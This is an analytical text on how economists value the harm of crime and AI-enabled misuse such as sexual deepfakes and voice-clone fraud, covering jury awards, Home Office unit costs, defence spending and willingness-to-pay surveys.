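| Crime, including attempts where relevant | Tangible costs | Pain, suffering and lost quality of life | Share that is intangible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | $1,030,000 | $1,910,000 | 65% |
| Rape or sexual assault | $5,100 | $81,400 | 94% |
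| Robbery with injury | $5,200 | $13,800 | 73% |
| Assault | $1,550 | $7,800 | 83% |

The usual objection to using jury awards to value harm is that the cases that reach a jury are unusually severe. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 victims suffer harm worth $2,000 and the other 100 suffer harm worth $40,000, so the average is $5,800. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go to trial, juries will see 9 mild cases and 20 severe ones. Even if they value every case correctly, the average award will be about $28,200, nearly five times the average harm across all victims.

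Allowing for severity, as Miller and colleagues do, can correct this. An analyst who knows which cases are severe can weight the two groups by their real numbers and get back to $5,800. But the correction works only for differences that appear in the data. Two victims with the same injury and the same medical bills may suffer very differently, and the one who suffers more is probably more likely to sue. A victim also needs a defendant who can pay, and few offenders can. The Institute for Women's Policy Research's *The Financial Cost of Rape* notes that about 60% of rape victims do not report to the police, so jurors see a small and unusual share of cases.

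Adjusted for inflation and converted to pounds, the American jury-based figure of $81,400 for a rape or sexual assault comes to roughly £110,000 in 2019–20 prices, about four times the Home Office's £26,340. The gap would probably be wider if both figures covered the same offences, because the American one includes sexual assaults that the Home Office would not count as rape. Part of the gap may come from which cases reach a jury. But juries can also compensate victims for any harm described in court, whereas the Home Office counts only the effects on its list. The jury figure is therefore likely to be too high and the Home Office's QALY figure too low, though these two figures are not enough to determine where between them the true cost lies.

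Later American work has not settled the matter. The Institute for Women's Policy Research cites a study that combined jury awards with injury data and medical costs and estimated that a rape costs society as a whole, including the victim, $240,776 in 2008 dollars. The research organisation NORC started work in 2020 on new methods to update the 1996 estimates, according to its *Personal costs of crime are lasting and unequal*.

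The jury method also works poorly for sexual deepfakes, because it predicts awards partly from out-of-pocket costs and the severity of the injury, and a deepfake victim may have neither medical bills nor a physical injury. A formula that works for burn victims would therefore predict a small award even if she was badly harmed. Awards in actual deepfake cases would be a better basis, but the first ones are likely to come from the most serious cases and those against the wealthiest defendants.

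### Which unit cost could stand in for a sexual deepfake

There is no official unit cost for intimate-image abuse, so a regulator has to use one estimated for another crime. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026), a set of amendments to the estimates by Haslam and colleagues, gives the latest totals. The fraud figures below are in 2023–24 prices and the rest are in 2019–20 prices.

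| Crime against an individual | Distress and injury | Total unit cost | How well it fits a sexual deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | £270 | £750 | Happens online, but covers viruses and hacked accounts |
| Fraud | £610 | £2,880 | Involves deception, but the main loss is money |
| Other sexual offences | £4,210 | £6,030 | A sexual violation, but not through an image |
| Rape | £26,340 | £42,200 | Includes effects of a violent physical attack |

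"Other sexual offences" is the best of these. The victim has been sexually violated by another person, and physical injuries account for less than 1% of the harm, so almost all of the figure is the money value of distress.

Only the distress, lost output (£990) and health services (£400) parts of the £6,030 should carry over to deepfakes. With distress at the £3,715 that the published inputs give for the three emotional effects, these come to about £5,100 per victim. The £6,030 also includes £130 of defence expenditure, a share of what people spend on building security and guards, which don't protect anyone from a deepfake. Another £290 is for the police and criminal justice system. That amount is low partly because police record only about one in 18 of these offences, and the rate for deepfakes could be quite different. The cost of police work and of getting images taken down would have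 to come from other data.

The £990 for lost output is not fully independent of the figure for distress. It represents about 48 hours of work. Of these, 14 are time off, based on a survey question last asked in 2008–09. The other 34 are hours lost to working more slowly, which Haslam and colleagues estimate from the same likelihoods, weights and durations that they use for distress. If they have misjudged how long anxiety lasts, both figures will be wrong in the same direction.

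The £5,100 could be too high. It assumes the victim knows about the crime, because the likelihoods come from people who disclosed it in a survey. Many people in fake images may never find out about them. If a regulator counts victims by searching websites for images and applies £5,100 to each person found, the total will include distress that never happened. Some victims may also find a crude fake less distressing than an assault.

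There are at least as many reasons why the estimate could be too low. Unlike an assault, an image can reappear at any time, so anxiety may last longer than 19 months. The model omits humiliation and damage to relationships, and a victim who loses her job over the image loses far more than 48 hours of work.

Age adds to the uncertainty. Haslam and colleagues estimate that nearly half of "other sexual offences" have victims under 16, but the likelihoods of distress are based on adults. Heeks and colleagues acknowledge that children may be affected more or less than adults, and that assuming they are affected equally is likely to bias the results. A regulator whose main concern is fake nudes of schoolchildren therefore has very little evidence for valuing the distress they cause.

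The model does make clear what a better estimate needs. Using the semi-violent durations, the average cost of distress per victim is

$$H = £2{,}620 f + £5{,}920 d + £14{,}660 a$$

where *f*, *d* and *a* are the shares of victims who suffer fear, depression and anxiety. A survey of deepfake victims that asked about these three effects, and how long they lasted, could replace every borrowed number except the weights and the value of a QALY. The share with anxiety matters most, since each additional ten percentage points adds about £1,470 to the average.

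### Other AI-enabled harms to identified victims

The same question about duration arises for voice-clone fraud. Haslam and colleagues class fraud as non-violent, so they assume a victim's depression and anxiety last two months. That may be about right for someone whose card details were stolen, but the mother in the first section believed her son had been in a car accident. Using their likelihoods for fraud, the cost per victim is about £375 with the non-violent durations and about £1,590 with the semi-violent ones. Cornwell and Watkins' later average of £613 for all frauds is probably too low for the distress caused by frauds that impersonate a relative.

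Dutton (2021), *Flawed Economics Behind Online Harms Regulation*, reports an official British estimate of £2,176 million over ten years for cyberstalking, which AI tools could make easier. This is the largest figure among the seven online harms that the government priced. Dutton objects that the government's analysis quantifies these harms after describing the challenges of doing so, but an uncertain figure can still be useful if readers can see how uncertain it is. A more practical problem is that a ten-year total does not give a unit cost without the number of victims. DSIT's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the impact assessment for that law, prices harms including cyberstalking and cyberbullying, but not intimate-image abuse.

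### One image shared many times

A fake image can spread to thousands of people, and the total harm depends on whether the analyst counts victims, images or shares. Suppose someone posts a fake image of a woman and 600 people repost it. Counting each repost as a new offence, with £3,715 of distress each time, would put the harm at about £2.2 million, the value the Home Office assigns to the loss of a life in a homicide. This would overstate her distress, because each £3,715 already includes up to 19 months of anxiety, and the total would count the same months 600 times.

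It is better to count each victim once and let the spread of the image affect how likely the distress is and how long it lasts. If the image resurfaces a year after a victim first saw it and her anxiety starts again from the beginning, the anxiety will last 31 months in all, at a cost of about £23,750. Treating this as two separate incidents would give £29,320, because the seven overlapping months would be counted twice.

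Under the same rule, thirty fake images of one person, made by the same offender in the same week, are one incident with one victim. An image that shows three people has three victims. A new image by a different offender a few years later is a new incident. Police may count incidents differently, for example by recording each person who shared the image as a separate offender, so an analyst who uses police incident counts has to convert them to victim counts first.

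Researchers who use crime surveys have to decide how to count repeated crimes against the same person. Miller and colleagues accepted victims' own counts, up to ten incidents per series, and tested how higher and lower limits would change the results. An analyst of deepfakes could do the same for images that resurface, by limiting how many times the distress is counted as starting again and reporting the total under several limits.

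Counting this way also makes it possible to value a rule that requires platforms to remove images quickly. Such a rule would not reduce the number of victims, so multiplying that number by a fixed unit cost would show no benefit. But if fast removal shortened anxiety from 19 months to six, the cost for a victim with anxiety would fall from £14,660 to about £4,660. If 18% of victims have anxiety, the average saving is about £1,800 per victim.

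## Counting what is spent on defence

Crime also costs people who never become victims. Banks run fraud-detection software on every account, and the sister in the first section now ignores calls from unknown numbers. Analysts can use defence expenditure, the money and time that people spend to prevent harm, in two ways. They can count it as a cost, because the money and time could have been used for something else. They can also treat it as evidence of how much people mind a risk, since a sensible person would not pay £100 to avoid a risk unless avoiding it was worth at least that much to her. The second use requires much stronger assumptions.

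### What a purchase reveals

Environmental economists developed the theory of defensive spending for purchases such as bottled water and air filters, and they call it *averting expenditure*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) lists it as one of four parts of what people would pay to reduce a health risk, along with treatment, lost earnings and time, and the money value of pain and anxiety. A tally of victims' losses omits averting expenditure.

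Suppose an app that screens phone calls costs £30 a year and lowers the buyer's chance of being defrauded that year from 6% to 5%. If *c* is the price, Δ*p* the reduction in risk and *v* what avoiding one fraud is worth to her, she will buy the app only if

$$c \le \Delta p \times v$$

If a woman pays £30 for an app that cuts her risk of being defrauded from 6% to 5%, avoiding a fraud is worth at least £3,000 to her (£30 / 0.01). If two million people buy the app, the £60 million they spend is a lower bound on their willingness to pay for the protection. That total leaves out anything extra they would have paid, the 5% risk that remains, and the value of protection to people who would have paid only £20 and so did not buy the app.

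The bound fails if the app has other uses. If it also blocks sales calls, and the buyer would pay £20 for that alone, only £10 of the £30 price is evidence of what the buyer would pay to avoid fraud, and the implied value of avoiding one fraud falls to £1,000.

It also fails if the buyer is wrong about the risk. If an advertisement has convinced her that the app cuts her risk by ten percentage points, her £30 implies a value of only £300. An analyst who used the true figure of one point would overstate the value tenfold. And someone who has never heard of voice cloning will not pay anything to guard against it. The EPA warns that people's choices can be used to value only the risks they know about and understand, and gives the example of polluted groundwater, which homeowners may not detect.

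Spending that the law requires does not show what the buyer would have paid voluntarily. Banks check their customers' identities partly because money-laundering rules require it, and some would do less if they could. Counting such spending as evidence of harm also makes a regulator's argument circular. Suppose the consent check from the first section becomes law and costs voice-cloning companies £27 million a year. If a later impact assessment counts that £27 million as a measure of the harm from cloned voices, a stricter rule that costs more to follow will make the harm look larger.

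### Why the bound can fail for well-informed buyers

Economists long assumed that averting expenditure was at least a safe lower bound, because some effects of pollution, such as the unpleasantness of dirty air, are impossible to buy off. Courant and Porter (1981), in *Averting Expenditure and the Cost of Pollution*, showed that this is not always true. In their simplest model, people buy soap to stay clean, and cleaner air makes soap go further. The same reasoning applies to people who buy protection against fraud. Let *A* be how safe their surroundings are, *P* the cost of a unit of protection, which falls as *A* rises, and *q* the amount of protection they buy. For a small improvement in safety,

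$$\text{willingness to pay} = -q\,\frac{dP}{dA} \qquad\qquad \text{fall in spending} = -q\,\frac{dP}{dA} - P\,\frac{dq}{dA}$$

People's spending on protection falls by less than the improvement is worth to them, because they buy more protection when it becomes cheaper.

Suppose a company telephones suppliers to confirm payment requests. While cloned voices are common, each check needs a second call and a code word and costs £10, so the company checks only its 100 largest payments a month, for £1,000. If cloned voices disappeared, a check would cost £4 and the company might check 150 payments, for £600. Its spending would fall by £400, but the improvement would be worth at least £600 to it, because the original 100 checks would cost £600 less. If it checked 300 payments instead, its spending would rise from £1,000 to £1,200, even though the threat had gone.

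Spending can overstate the harm too. Suppose another company used to rely on recognising its suppliers' voices, which cost £200 a month in staff time. After cloned voices appear, it could restore its old level of safety for £600 a month, but it buys a verification system for £1,000 a month because the extra £400 makes it much safer than before. Its spending has risen by £800 a month, but cloned voices have cost it at most £400, the increase needed to restore its old level of safety. Courant and Porter give the similar example of people with impure water who install such elaborate purifiers that their water is cleaner than other people's elsewhere.

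They also show that if pollution bothers people directly, as well as through cleaning costs, spending may be neither an upper nor a lower bound unless the analyst knows people's tastes. Fraud probably works like this, since people can dislike suspicious calls even when they are well protected. *Averting Behavior and Policy Evaluation* (1995) uses a safer measure, the saving in defence spending with outcomes kept the same. In the payment checks example, that is the £600, not the £400. To calculate it, an analyst needs to know what each check costs with and without the threat, which company accounts rarely contain.

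### The cybercrime cost studies

Counting defence spending as a cost avoids these problems of interpretation, but it still requires finding the figures. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, led the best-known attempt, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012), after Britain's Ministry of Defence asked for a sober account of what cybercrime costs. The paper uses four categories.

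| Category | What it covers | Example from the cloned-voice call |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal revenue | The offender's gross receipts | The £2,000 |
| Direct losses | Loss, damage and suffering of the victim | The £2,000 and the hours on the phone to the bank |
| Indirect losses | Losses that arise because the crime exists, whether or not a given attempt succeeds | The sister's loss of trust in phone calls |
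| Defence costs | Prevention, including the inconvenience it causes | The bank's fraud-detection software |

Anderson and colleagues calculate the total cost to society by adding direct losses, indirect losses and defence costs. They leave out criminal revenue because victims' losses already include most of it, but it is useful for comparison. A thief who steals copper wire from a railway may earn very little and cause tens of thousands of pounds in damage.

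Anderson and colleagues use different categories from those in the official British estimates. They count law enforcement as a defence cost, whereas Cornwell and Watkins list police work separately from prevention. Anderson and colleagues also define direct losses to include distress, but leave it out in practice because it is hard to measure.

"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" compares what spammers earn with what others spend to stop them. A single botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, sent about a third of all spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on preventing spam probably exceeded $1 billion. That spending covered all spam, so a fairer comparison assigns a third of it to this botnet, which gives about $120 of prevention for every dollar the owners earned.

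The ratio does not show that the filters were a waste of money, because without them more spam would have reached people, the botnet would probably have earned more, and users would have lost more time. Anderson and colleagues make the narrower argument that arresting a few spammers would have been cheaper than filtering their messages everywhere. They blame the failure to arrest them partly on Russia, which had not co-operated enough.

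For other crimes the balance is different. The next table uses their worldwide estimates, mostly for 2010.

| Target | Losses and clean-up | Defence costs | Defence per dollar of losses and clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online banking | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.45 |
| Payment cards | $9.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.26 |
| Infected computers and botnets | $10.0 billion | $14.8 billion | $1.47 |

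The card figures leave out $30 billion of indirect losses from consumers and merchants who avoid online sales because they fear fraud. For tax and welfare fraud, Anderson and colleagues conclude that defence costs much less than offenders take.

All these figures are rough. About two-thirds of the $14.8 billion is a $10 billion estimate for companies' general defences. Anderson and colleagues chose this figure cautiously because system administrators mostly do other work and internal controls have other purposes, and they say that it is probably right only to an order of magnitude. To estimate household spending on antivirus software in Britain, they assumed that 88% of homes with broadband had a product worth $10, whether or not the household paid for it. Elsewhere in the paper they put the anti-fraud measures of banks and retailers at $7 billion, twice the total of the banking and card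 rows. The higher figure would fit better with their conclusion that defence against card fraud costs about as much as the fraud.

The estimates for infected computers support the paper's main recommendation, which is to spend less on preventing computer crime and more on catching criminals. Of the $14.8 billion spent, only $0.4 billion went to law enforcement, so the world spent about $36 on software, patches and company defences for every dollar on policing. Even if the guess for company defences were three times too high, the ratio would still be about 19 to one.

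Anderson and a partly new team repeated the exercise seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached much the same conclusions. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defence against the infrastructure behind them and behind payment fraud cost tens of dollars. Clayton, a member of the team, put the cost of defence at around $100 a person in *Plus Ça Change* (2019), a talk on both studies. The difference between "tens" and "around $100" suggests how imprecise these estimates are.

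### Why defence spending is a poor yearly measure of harm

Defence expenditure would mislead a regulator who tracked it from year to year as a sign of whether AI misuse is getting worse. In an invented example, offenders attempt frauds worth £100 million in the starting year, and defences costing £10 million stop 40% of them.

| Situation | Attempted fraud | Defence | Share stopped | Losses | Losses plus defence |
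|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | £100m | £10m | 40% | £60m | £70m |
| Attacks double, defences stay the same | £200m | £10m | 40% | £120m | £130m |
| Attacks double, firms buy more defence | £200m | £25m | 60% | £80m | £105m |
| Attacks stay the same, firms buy more defence | £100m | £25m | 60% | £40m | £65m |
| Attacks stay the same, better defences get cheaper | £100m | £5m | 60% | £40m | £45m |

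Defence spending rises to £25 million both when attacks double and when they don't, but stays at £10 million in the case with the highest losses. In the fourth row, successful defence cuts losses by a third, but anyone who looked only at spending would conclude that the problem had become two and a half times worse.

Losses plus defence spending is a better measure, and it falls slightly in the fourth row. But even that total does not necessarily fall when defences improve. The number of crimes suffered by victims in the United States fell from 40 million in 1995 to 18.7 million in 2010. David Anderson points out in *The Cost of Crime* (2011) that if extra spending on prevention caused the fall, the total cost of crime may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

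Figures for British payment fraud are hard to interpret. *Evolution of Cybercrime Costs (I)* (Security Boulevard, 2020), a security company's summary of the 2019 study, reports that losses rose from £441 million in 2010 to £731.8 million in 2017, and that banks prevented an estimated £1.4 billion more. Losses rose by two-thirds, but Clayton notes that the volume of payments more than doubled, and he concluded that the defenders were winning. The prevented £1.4 billion should not be counted as a cost of fraud, because nobody lost it. It is useful only for judging how large the threat was and how well the defences worked.

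The timing of purchases also distorts yearly figures. If a bank buys a £50 million detection system that lasts five years, its spending jumps in one year and then drops, although the protection is the same throughout. Analysts should spread the purchase price over the life of the system.

Spending on defence can also move from one budget to another. David Anderson gives the example of Grove City, Pennsylvania, which added $678,394 to its police budget in 2010. If the extra officers had no effect on crime but let residents spend $1 million less on their own protection, society would still be better off by about $320,000. If a government built a free system for verifying identity, companies might spend less on their own checks. A count of company spending alone would then fall, even if the public system cost more than the companies saved.

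### Defences against AI misuse

Defences against AI misuse mostly add to measures that people already took against older frauds, so most of them have several purposes.

| Defence | Who pays | What else it does | Cost that accounts usually miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Banks, platforms and their customers | Meets money-laundering rules | Customers' time, and people whom the check wrongly rejects |
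| Deepfake detection | Banks and platforms | Catches other edited images and recordings | Genuine callers whom the software flags |
| Call-back procedures | Companies and their suppliers | Catches invoice errors and ordinary email fraud | Staff time on both sides |
| Staff training | Employers | Teaches general security | Working hours |
| Code words and caution about calls | Families | Protects against impostors who don't use AI | Time and missed calls |

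Company spending is the easiest part to find, but the published totals do not isolate AI-enabled harms. Cornwell and Watkins' figure of £871 million for banks' fraud prevention covers all fraud against individuals, and Lukosiute and colleagues' figure of $100 billion for defence covers all cybercrime worldwide.

An estimate for AI therefore has to start from individual measures. For each measure *j*, let *F* be the fixed yearly cost, *n* the number of checks, *k* the fee per check, *h* the hours of people's time that each check takes, *w* the value of an hour, and *s* the share of the cost that would not exist without AI:

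$$D_{AI} = \sum_j s_j \left[F_j + n_j\,(k_j + h_j w_j)\right]$$

Britain has about 1.4 million firms with employees. If each made one extra five-minute call-back a week to confirm a payment, taking up one person at each end, with each person's time costing £20 an hour, the calls would cost about £173 a firm and £243 million a year in total. But business email compromise was common before voice cloning, so many firms would make these calls anyway. In the FBI's records for 2025, complaints that mention AI account for only 1% of losses from business email compromise. If *s* were also 1%, the cost due to AI would be about £2.4 million. The AI label is unreliable, however, as the second section explained, and fear of cloned voices may lead firms to make many more calls than actual losses would justify. The true share could be anywhere between 1% and 100%, and estimating it would require asking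 firms why they started calling.

The largest gap is the time honest people spend protecting themselves. David Anderson estimated that Americans spend $164 billion worth of time a year locking and unlocking doors, roughly $700 per adult and nearly a tenth of his $1.7 trillion total for the cost of crime. Such estimates are very sensitive to how many seconds the analyst assumes each task takes. For example, if AI caused each of the 50 million or so residents of England and Wales aged 16 or over to spend one more minute a week proving their identity, and an hour were worth £10, the cost would be about £430 million a year, half of what banks spend on prevention. At ten seconds a week, it would be £72 million.

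David Anderson's figures also cannot be applied directly to AI because he compares the present with a world in which everyone obeys the law. The right comparison for AI is a world where fraud exists but fraudsters have no AI tools. People there would still lock their doors and use passwords, so only the extra precautions people take because of AI count.

Sellers of detection software publish forecasts for their own markets, but these can at best help analysts check the order of magnitude of an estimate built from other data. Ross Anderson told MIT Technology Review that many private-sector reports on cybercrime are "basically marketing brochures" from organisations that benefit from scaring people. Forecasts also predict sales rather than record spending, and they leave out companies' own staff and their customers' time. Even estimates of past sales disagree, and the highest of the three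 that Lukosiute and colleagues found was over 50% above the lowest.

Fear can raise defence spending before losses rise. In 2019 Clayton predicted that in the short term "deep fakes and AI will sound very scary", while the big money would still be in tax, welfare and VAT fraud. Spending can also fall while the threat grows, because AI makes some defences better or cheaper. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial for this reason.

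Defence costs can depend only weakly on the amount of harm, and detection software is an especially clear example. Suppose a bank screens 10 million genuine calls a year and 1,000 calls with cloned voices. The software catches 95% of the cloned voices but also flags 1% of genuine callers. It therefore stops 950 frauds, but 100,000 honest customers each spend ten minutes proving who they are to a member of staff. If the customer's time is worth £10 an hour and the employee's £20, the false alarms cost £500,000, or about £530 for each fraud stopped. That is well below the £2,610 saved by preventing an average fraud. If only 100 cloned voices called the bank the following year, the false alarms would still cost £500,000, or about £5,300 for each fraud stopped.

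## What people would pay to reduce the risk

Spending on defence shows what people will pay for protection they can buy. But a household cannot buy a 10% cut in burglary across a whole town, or restore a familiar voice on the phone as good evidence of who is calling. Economists value changes like these by estimating people's willingness to pay (WTP) for them. *Revealed preference* methods infer WTP from choices people have already made, such as paying more for a house in a safer area. *Stated preference* methods ask people directly, usually through *contingent valuation*, in which an interviewer describes a change and asks whether the person would pay a given amount for it.

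### From a household's payment to a value per crime

A household that would pay $83 a year for less burglary has valued a lower risk. To get from there to the value of one burglary, analysts add up the payments of all households and divide by the number of crimes prevented:

$$V = \frac{W \times H}{s \times M}$$

*V* is the value of avoiding one crime, *W* the average yearly payment per household, *H* the number of households, *s* the share of crimes prevented and *M* the number of crimes in a year.

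*Willingness-To-Pay for Crime Control Programs* (Cohen, Rust and colleagues, 2004) applied the formula to five crimes, using telephone interviews with 1,300 American adults. An earlier report on the same survey, *Measuring Public Perceptions of Appropriate Prison Sentences* (Cohen, Rust and Steen, 2003), gives the wording. Interviewers said that a new programme had prevented one in ten crimes of a given type in the community last year, and asked whether the household would pay a certain amount per year to continue it. The first amount was a random multiple of $25, up to $200. If the person said yes, the interviewer tried $25 more; if no, $25 less. Interviewers asked each person about three of the five crimes and reminded them that they could otherwise spend the money on food or clothing. "Don't know" counted as a no.

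On average, households would pay at least $83 a year for a 10% cut in burglary, or about $8.5 billion across 103 million households. That cut amounted to 371,197 fewer burglaries, so avoiding one is worth about $23,000. The 2004 article has slightly higher values than the earlier report. The table compares them with the jury-based costs to victims from Miller and colleagues, which the 2003 report converts to 2000 dollars.

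| Crime | Value per crime avoided (2004 article) | Cost to the victim (earlier study) |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | $25,000 | $1,780 |
| Serious assault | $70,000 | $30,480 |
| Armed robbery | $232,000 | $24,100 |
| Rape and sexual assault | $237,000 | $110,490 |
| Murder | $9.7 million | $3.7 million |

In the 2003 figures, households offered $138 for a 10% cut in murder, only 1.7 times what they offered for the same cut in burglary. Yet the value per murder is about 400 times the value per burglary, mostly because burglaries were about 240 times as common.

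Converting willingness to pay into a value per harm avoided requires a count of harms, and counts of AI-enabled harm are poor. Suppose a survey finds that 25 million households would each pay £4 a year for a programme that halves voice-clone scams, or £100 million in all. If there are 20,000 such scams a year, avoiding one is worth £10,000. If there are 200,000, it is worth £1,000. The benefit of halving them is £100 million either way, because the count cancels out when the analyst multiplies the value per scam by the number prevented. A regulator whose rule would do roughly what the survey described can use the £100 million directly. But an analyst who multiplies the £10,000 from the low count by the number prevented under the high count will report a benefit of £1 billion.

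### What the payments include that loss counts leave out

If a burglary victim loses $1,780, a 10% cut in burglary saves the average household about $6.40 a year in expected victim costs. Respondents offered 13 times as much for that cut. *Benefits and costs* (2009), an essay on a law blog, gives similar figures. Property losses from home burglary averaged $4 per home per month, so a 10% cut would save less than $5 a year, but people in a survey offered about $100 a year for it.

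Avoidance explains part of the gap, as the essay emphasises. People buy locks, stay in at night and turn down flats on certain streets. These precautions reduce how much burglars steal, and people in a safer town would need fewer of them. Fear explains another part, and it affects many people who never become victims. Respondents also voted on a programme for the whole community, so they may have been paying for their neighbours' safety as well as their own. Cohen and colleagues suggest that earlier estimates were too low because they covered only the cost to the individual victim and left out everyone else's reduced quality of life.

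The gap surprised some economists, who had argued that survey values should be lower than jury awards. People usually demand more to accept a harm than they would pay to avoid it, and a jury award compensates someone for a harm that has already happened.

The amount a household would pay to reduce the risk already includes its own expected losses and the cost of the precautions it could drop. An analyst who adds this amount to a tally of losses and defence spending therefore counts those items twice.

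### Evidence from what people do

House prices are the classic source of revealed preferences about crime. In an invented example, two similar houses are in districts that differ only in burglary, and the second district has one more burglary a year per 100 homes. If the second house sells for £3,000 less, and a buyer could earn 4% a year on that money, choosing the first house means giving up £120 a year to avoid a one-in-a-hundred risk, which values a burglary at £12,000. Buyers spend real money, so overstating the value would cost them. But districts with more burglary usually also have worse schools, more noise and poorer transport, so a real price gap may reflect any of these.

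Economists estimate the best-known figure of this type, the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), from wages. If a job carries an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death each year and pays $900 more than a similar safe job, then 10,000 workers together receive $9 million for accepting one expected death, so the VSL is $9 million. Cohen and colleagues cite the economist Viscusi's 1998 VSL range of $3 million to $9 million. Their own survey value for a murder, with a 95% confidence interval of $8.0 million to $10.4 million, is near the top of that range, which gives the survey some support. A somewhat higher value makes sense because a household voting on a community programme also cares about its neighbours.

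The American government sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $10 million when it makes health and safety rules. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to catastrophe caused by advanced AI, not the misuse discussed here. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head, which was around $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The calculation also shows the limits of the VSL, which is estimated from tiny risks that workers accept for a few hundred dollars. Scaling it up to a 1% risk produces a sum that most people could not pay.

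Housing and labor markets don't help much in estimating what people would pay to avoid AI misuse. A cloned voice can reach any phone, so no street is safer than another, and few employers pay a premium for exposure to deepfakes. Estimates of most of the harm that loss counts miss therefore have to rely on stated preferences, which makes the quality of the surveys important.

### Four objections to survey values

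Andrew Wheeler, who researches policing, rejects such surveys. In *Notes on Valuing the Cost of Crime*, a June 2026 blog post that he drafted with AI from his own outline, he calls WTP estimates "junk" and argues that they wildly inflate the cost of crime. His main objection is that the payment is hypothetical. Participants in a street lighting survey that he reviewed received $1 for taking part and said they would pay $200 on average for better lights. Wheeler doubts that someone who sells their time for $1 would pay $200 in tax.

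Evidence from other surveys supports him. *The Influence of Scope, Frames, and Extreme Willingness to Pay Responses* (Lee and Fisher, 2019) analysed an online survey of 2,050 American adults, who could enter any amount they would pay to reduce four crimes. Like Cohen and colleagues' survey, it reminded people that they could otherwise spend the money on food and clothing. It also told them to answer as if they would really pay. One answer of $99,999 still accounted for $55 of the $119 average payment for one consumer fraud programme. More than half the respondents offered nothing.

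A yes-or-no question about a fixed amount prevents absurd answers, but people may agree too easily. In the survey by Cohen and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they would pay $25 a year to reduce rape and sexual assault, and 59% said they would pay $225. The small drop suggests that many people were supporting the cause without much regard for the amount. The question format seems to affect the results a great deal. The yes-or-no survey in 2000 gave an average of $83 for a 10% cut in burglary, while the open-ended survey in 2015 gave about $44 for a 50% cut, after Lee and Fisher capped the highest answers.

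The second objection is that the amount people offer barely changes with the size of the reduction. Lee and Fisher's respondents offered an average of $34.67 for a programme that would halve financial fraud, and $36.00 for one that would cut it by a quarter. Offering the same for both implies that increasing the cut from a quarter to a half is worth nothing. Someone who wants less fraud should pay more for the larger cut, though not necessarily twice as much, because the first reductions may matter most.

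This puzzle matters because the formula divides by the size of the reduction, so halving the reduction roughly doubles the value per crime. The next table shows how much the result depends on the size of the reduction and on how extreme answers are treated. "Capped" means Lee and Fisher lowered the top 5% of answers to the next highest answer.

| Crime | 50% cut, capped | 25% cut, capped | 25% cut, not capped |
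|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer fraud | $255 | $557 | $1,229 |
| Identity theft | $639 | $1,110 | $2,603 |
| Financial fraud | $2,007 | $4,168 | $12,232 |
| Burglary | $3,635 | $5,961 | $18,279 |

In other surveys too, the amount people offered to pay rose little or not at all with the size of the benefit. Lee and Fisher describe a survey on identity theft in which people offered $73 a year for a 25% reduction and $87 for a 75% reduction, which gave values of about $3,800 and $1,500 per theft. In a survey about drug treatment, people offered the same amount whether the programme would treat 100 people or 500.

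Cohen and colleagues offered only a 10% reduction, so their data cannot show whether the amount people would pay depends on the size of the reduction. If people would have paid the same $83 for a 20% reduction, the value per burglary would be about $11,500. If they would have paid $83 for a 5% reduction, it would be about $46,000.

Lee and Fisher's respondents did offer more for a programme that contained more. On average, they offered $35 for a financial fraud programme that combined repayment of victims, more policing and public education, and $18 for the same programme without repayment. Preferring repayment is reasonable, but the formula attributes the whole amount to preventing frauds, so including repayment roughly doubles the apparent value of avoiding a fraud.

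The third objection is that most people don't know the current risk. Cohen and colleagues did not tell respondents how common each crime was, and they concede that people who overestimate their risk will offer too much. Even with good information, the numbers are hard to judge. A 10% cut in murder amounted to about one death prevented per 66,000 households, and few people can say whether that is worth $20 or $200 a year to them. Lee and Fisher's survey stated the yearly number of victims and the average loss, but respondents still offered nearly the same amount whatever the size of the cut.

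The fourth difficulty is that what people would pay depends on their income. Suppose households in a rich suburb would pay £200 a year to cut fraud by half, and households in a poor town would pay £50 because that is all they can spare. If each area is assigned its own value, protecting the suburb looks four times as worthwhile, even if a fraud does more damage in the town. Lee and Fisher note that the economist Manski has made a similar criticism. A partial remedy is to use one average value for everyone, as the American government does with the VSL. The average still depends on who answers the phone survey, and the sample of Cohen and colleagues included somewhat too few people on low incomes.

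### What the values do to a budget

Wheeler's more basic objection is to how governments use the figures. A survey value for an aggravated assault is close to $100,000, whereas the police labour costs about $10,000. He can show a police chief that preventing ten assaults saves $100,000 in staff time, but the survey value is a hypothetical payment that adds nothing to the chief's budget. He also objects to an estimated benefit of about $180,000 per participant for a gun violence programme in Chicago. That estimate combines survey values with projections of lifetime offending.

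In the 2003 report, the survey values also raise the estimated cost of a high-risk young person taking up a life of crime. An earlier study put it at $1.3 million to $1.5 million, and the 2003 report puts it at $2.8 million to $3.3 million, though part of the increase is due to inflation. Cohen and colleagues add that their values would significantly strengthen the case for hiring more police.

Cohen defends the higher numbers because they "more fully represent the true cost of crime to society" (Vanderbilt University, *U.S. families willing to open wallets wider to reduce crime*, 2002). On this view, studies that counted only costs to victims and the justice system misled policy. Cohen and Picasso also argue that surveys have an advantage over market data, since people can judge programmes that do not yet exist and risks other than their own. Cohen and colleagues were nonetheless reluctant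 to treat their values as the definitive cost of crime, and advised analysts to run each calculation with both the old and the new figures.

Much of the disagreement is about whose costs count. The cost of police labour is the right figure for a police budget, but it is only part of what an assault costs society, so it does not show that a $100,000 social value is inflated. Counting only cash savings can also make a program look worse because it saves lives. Wheeler estimates that a system of microphones that detects gunfire saves about one life for every 100 shooting victims it covers, and he observes that a victim who survives runs up higher medical bills than one who dies.

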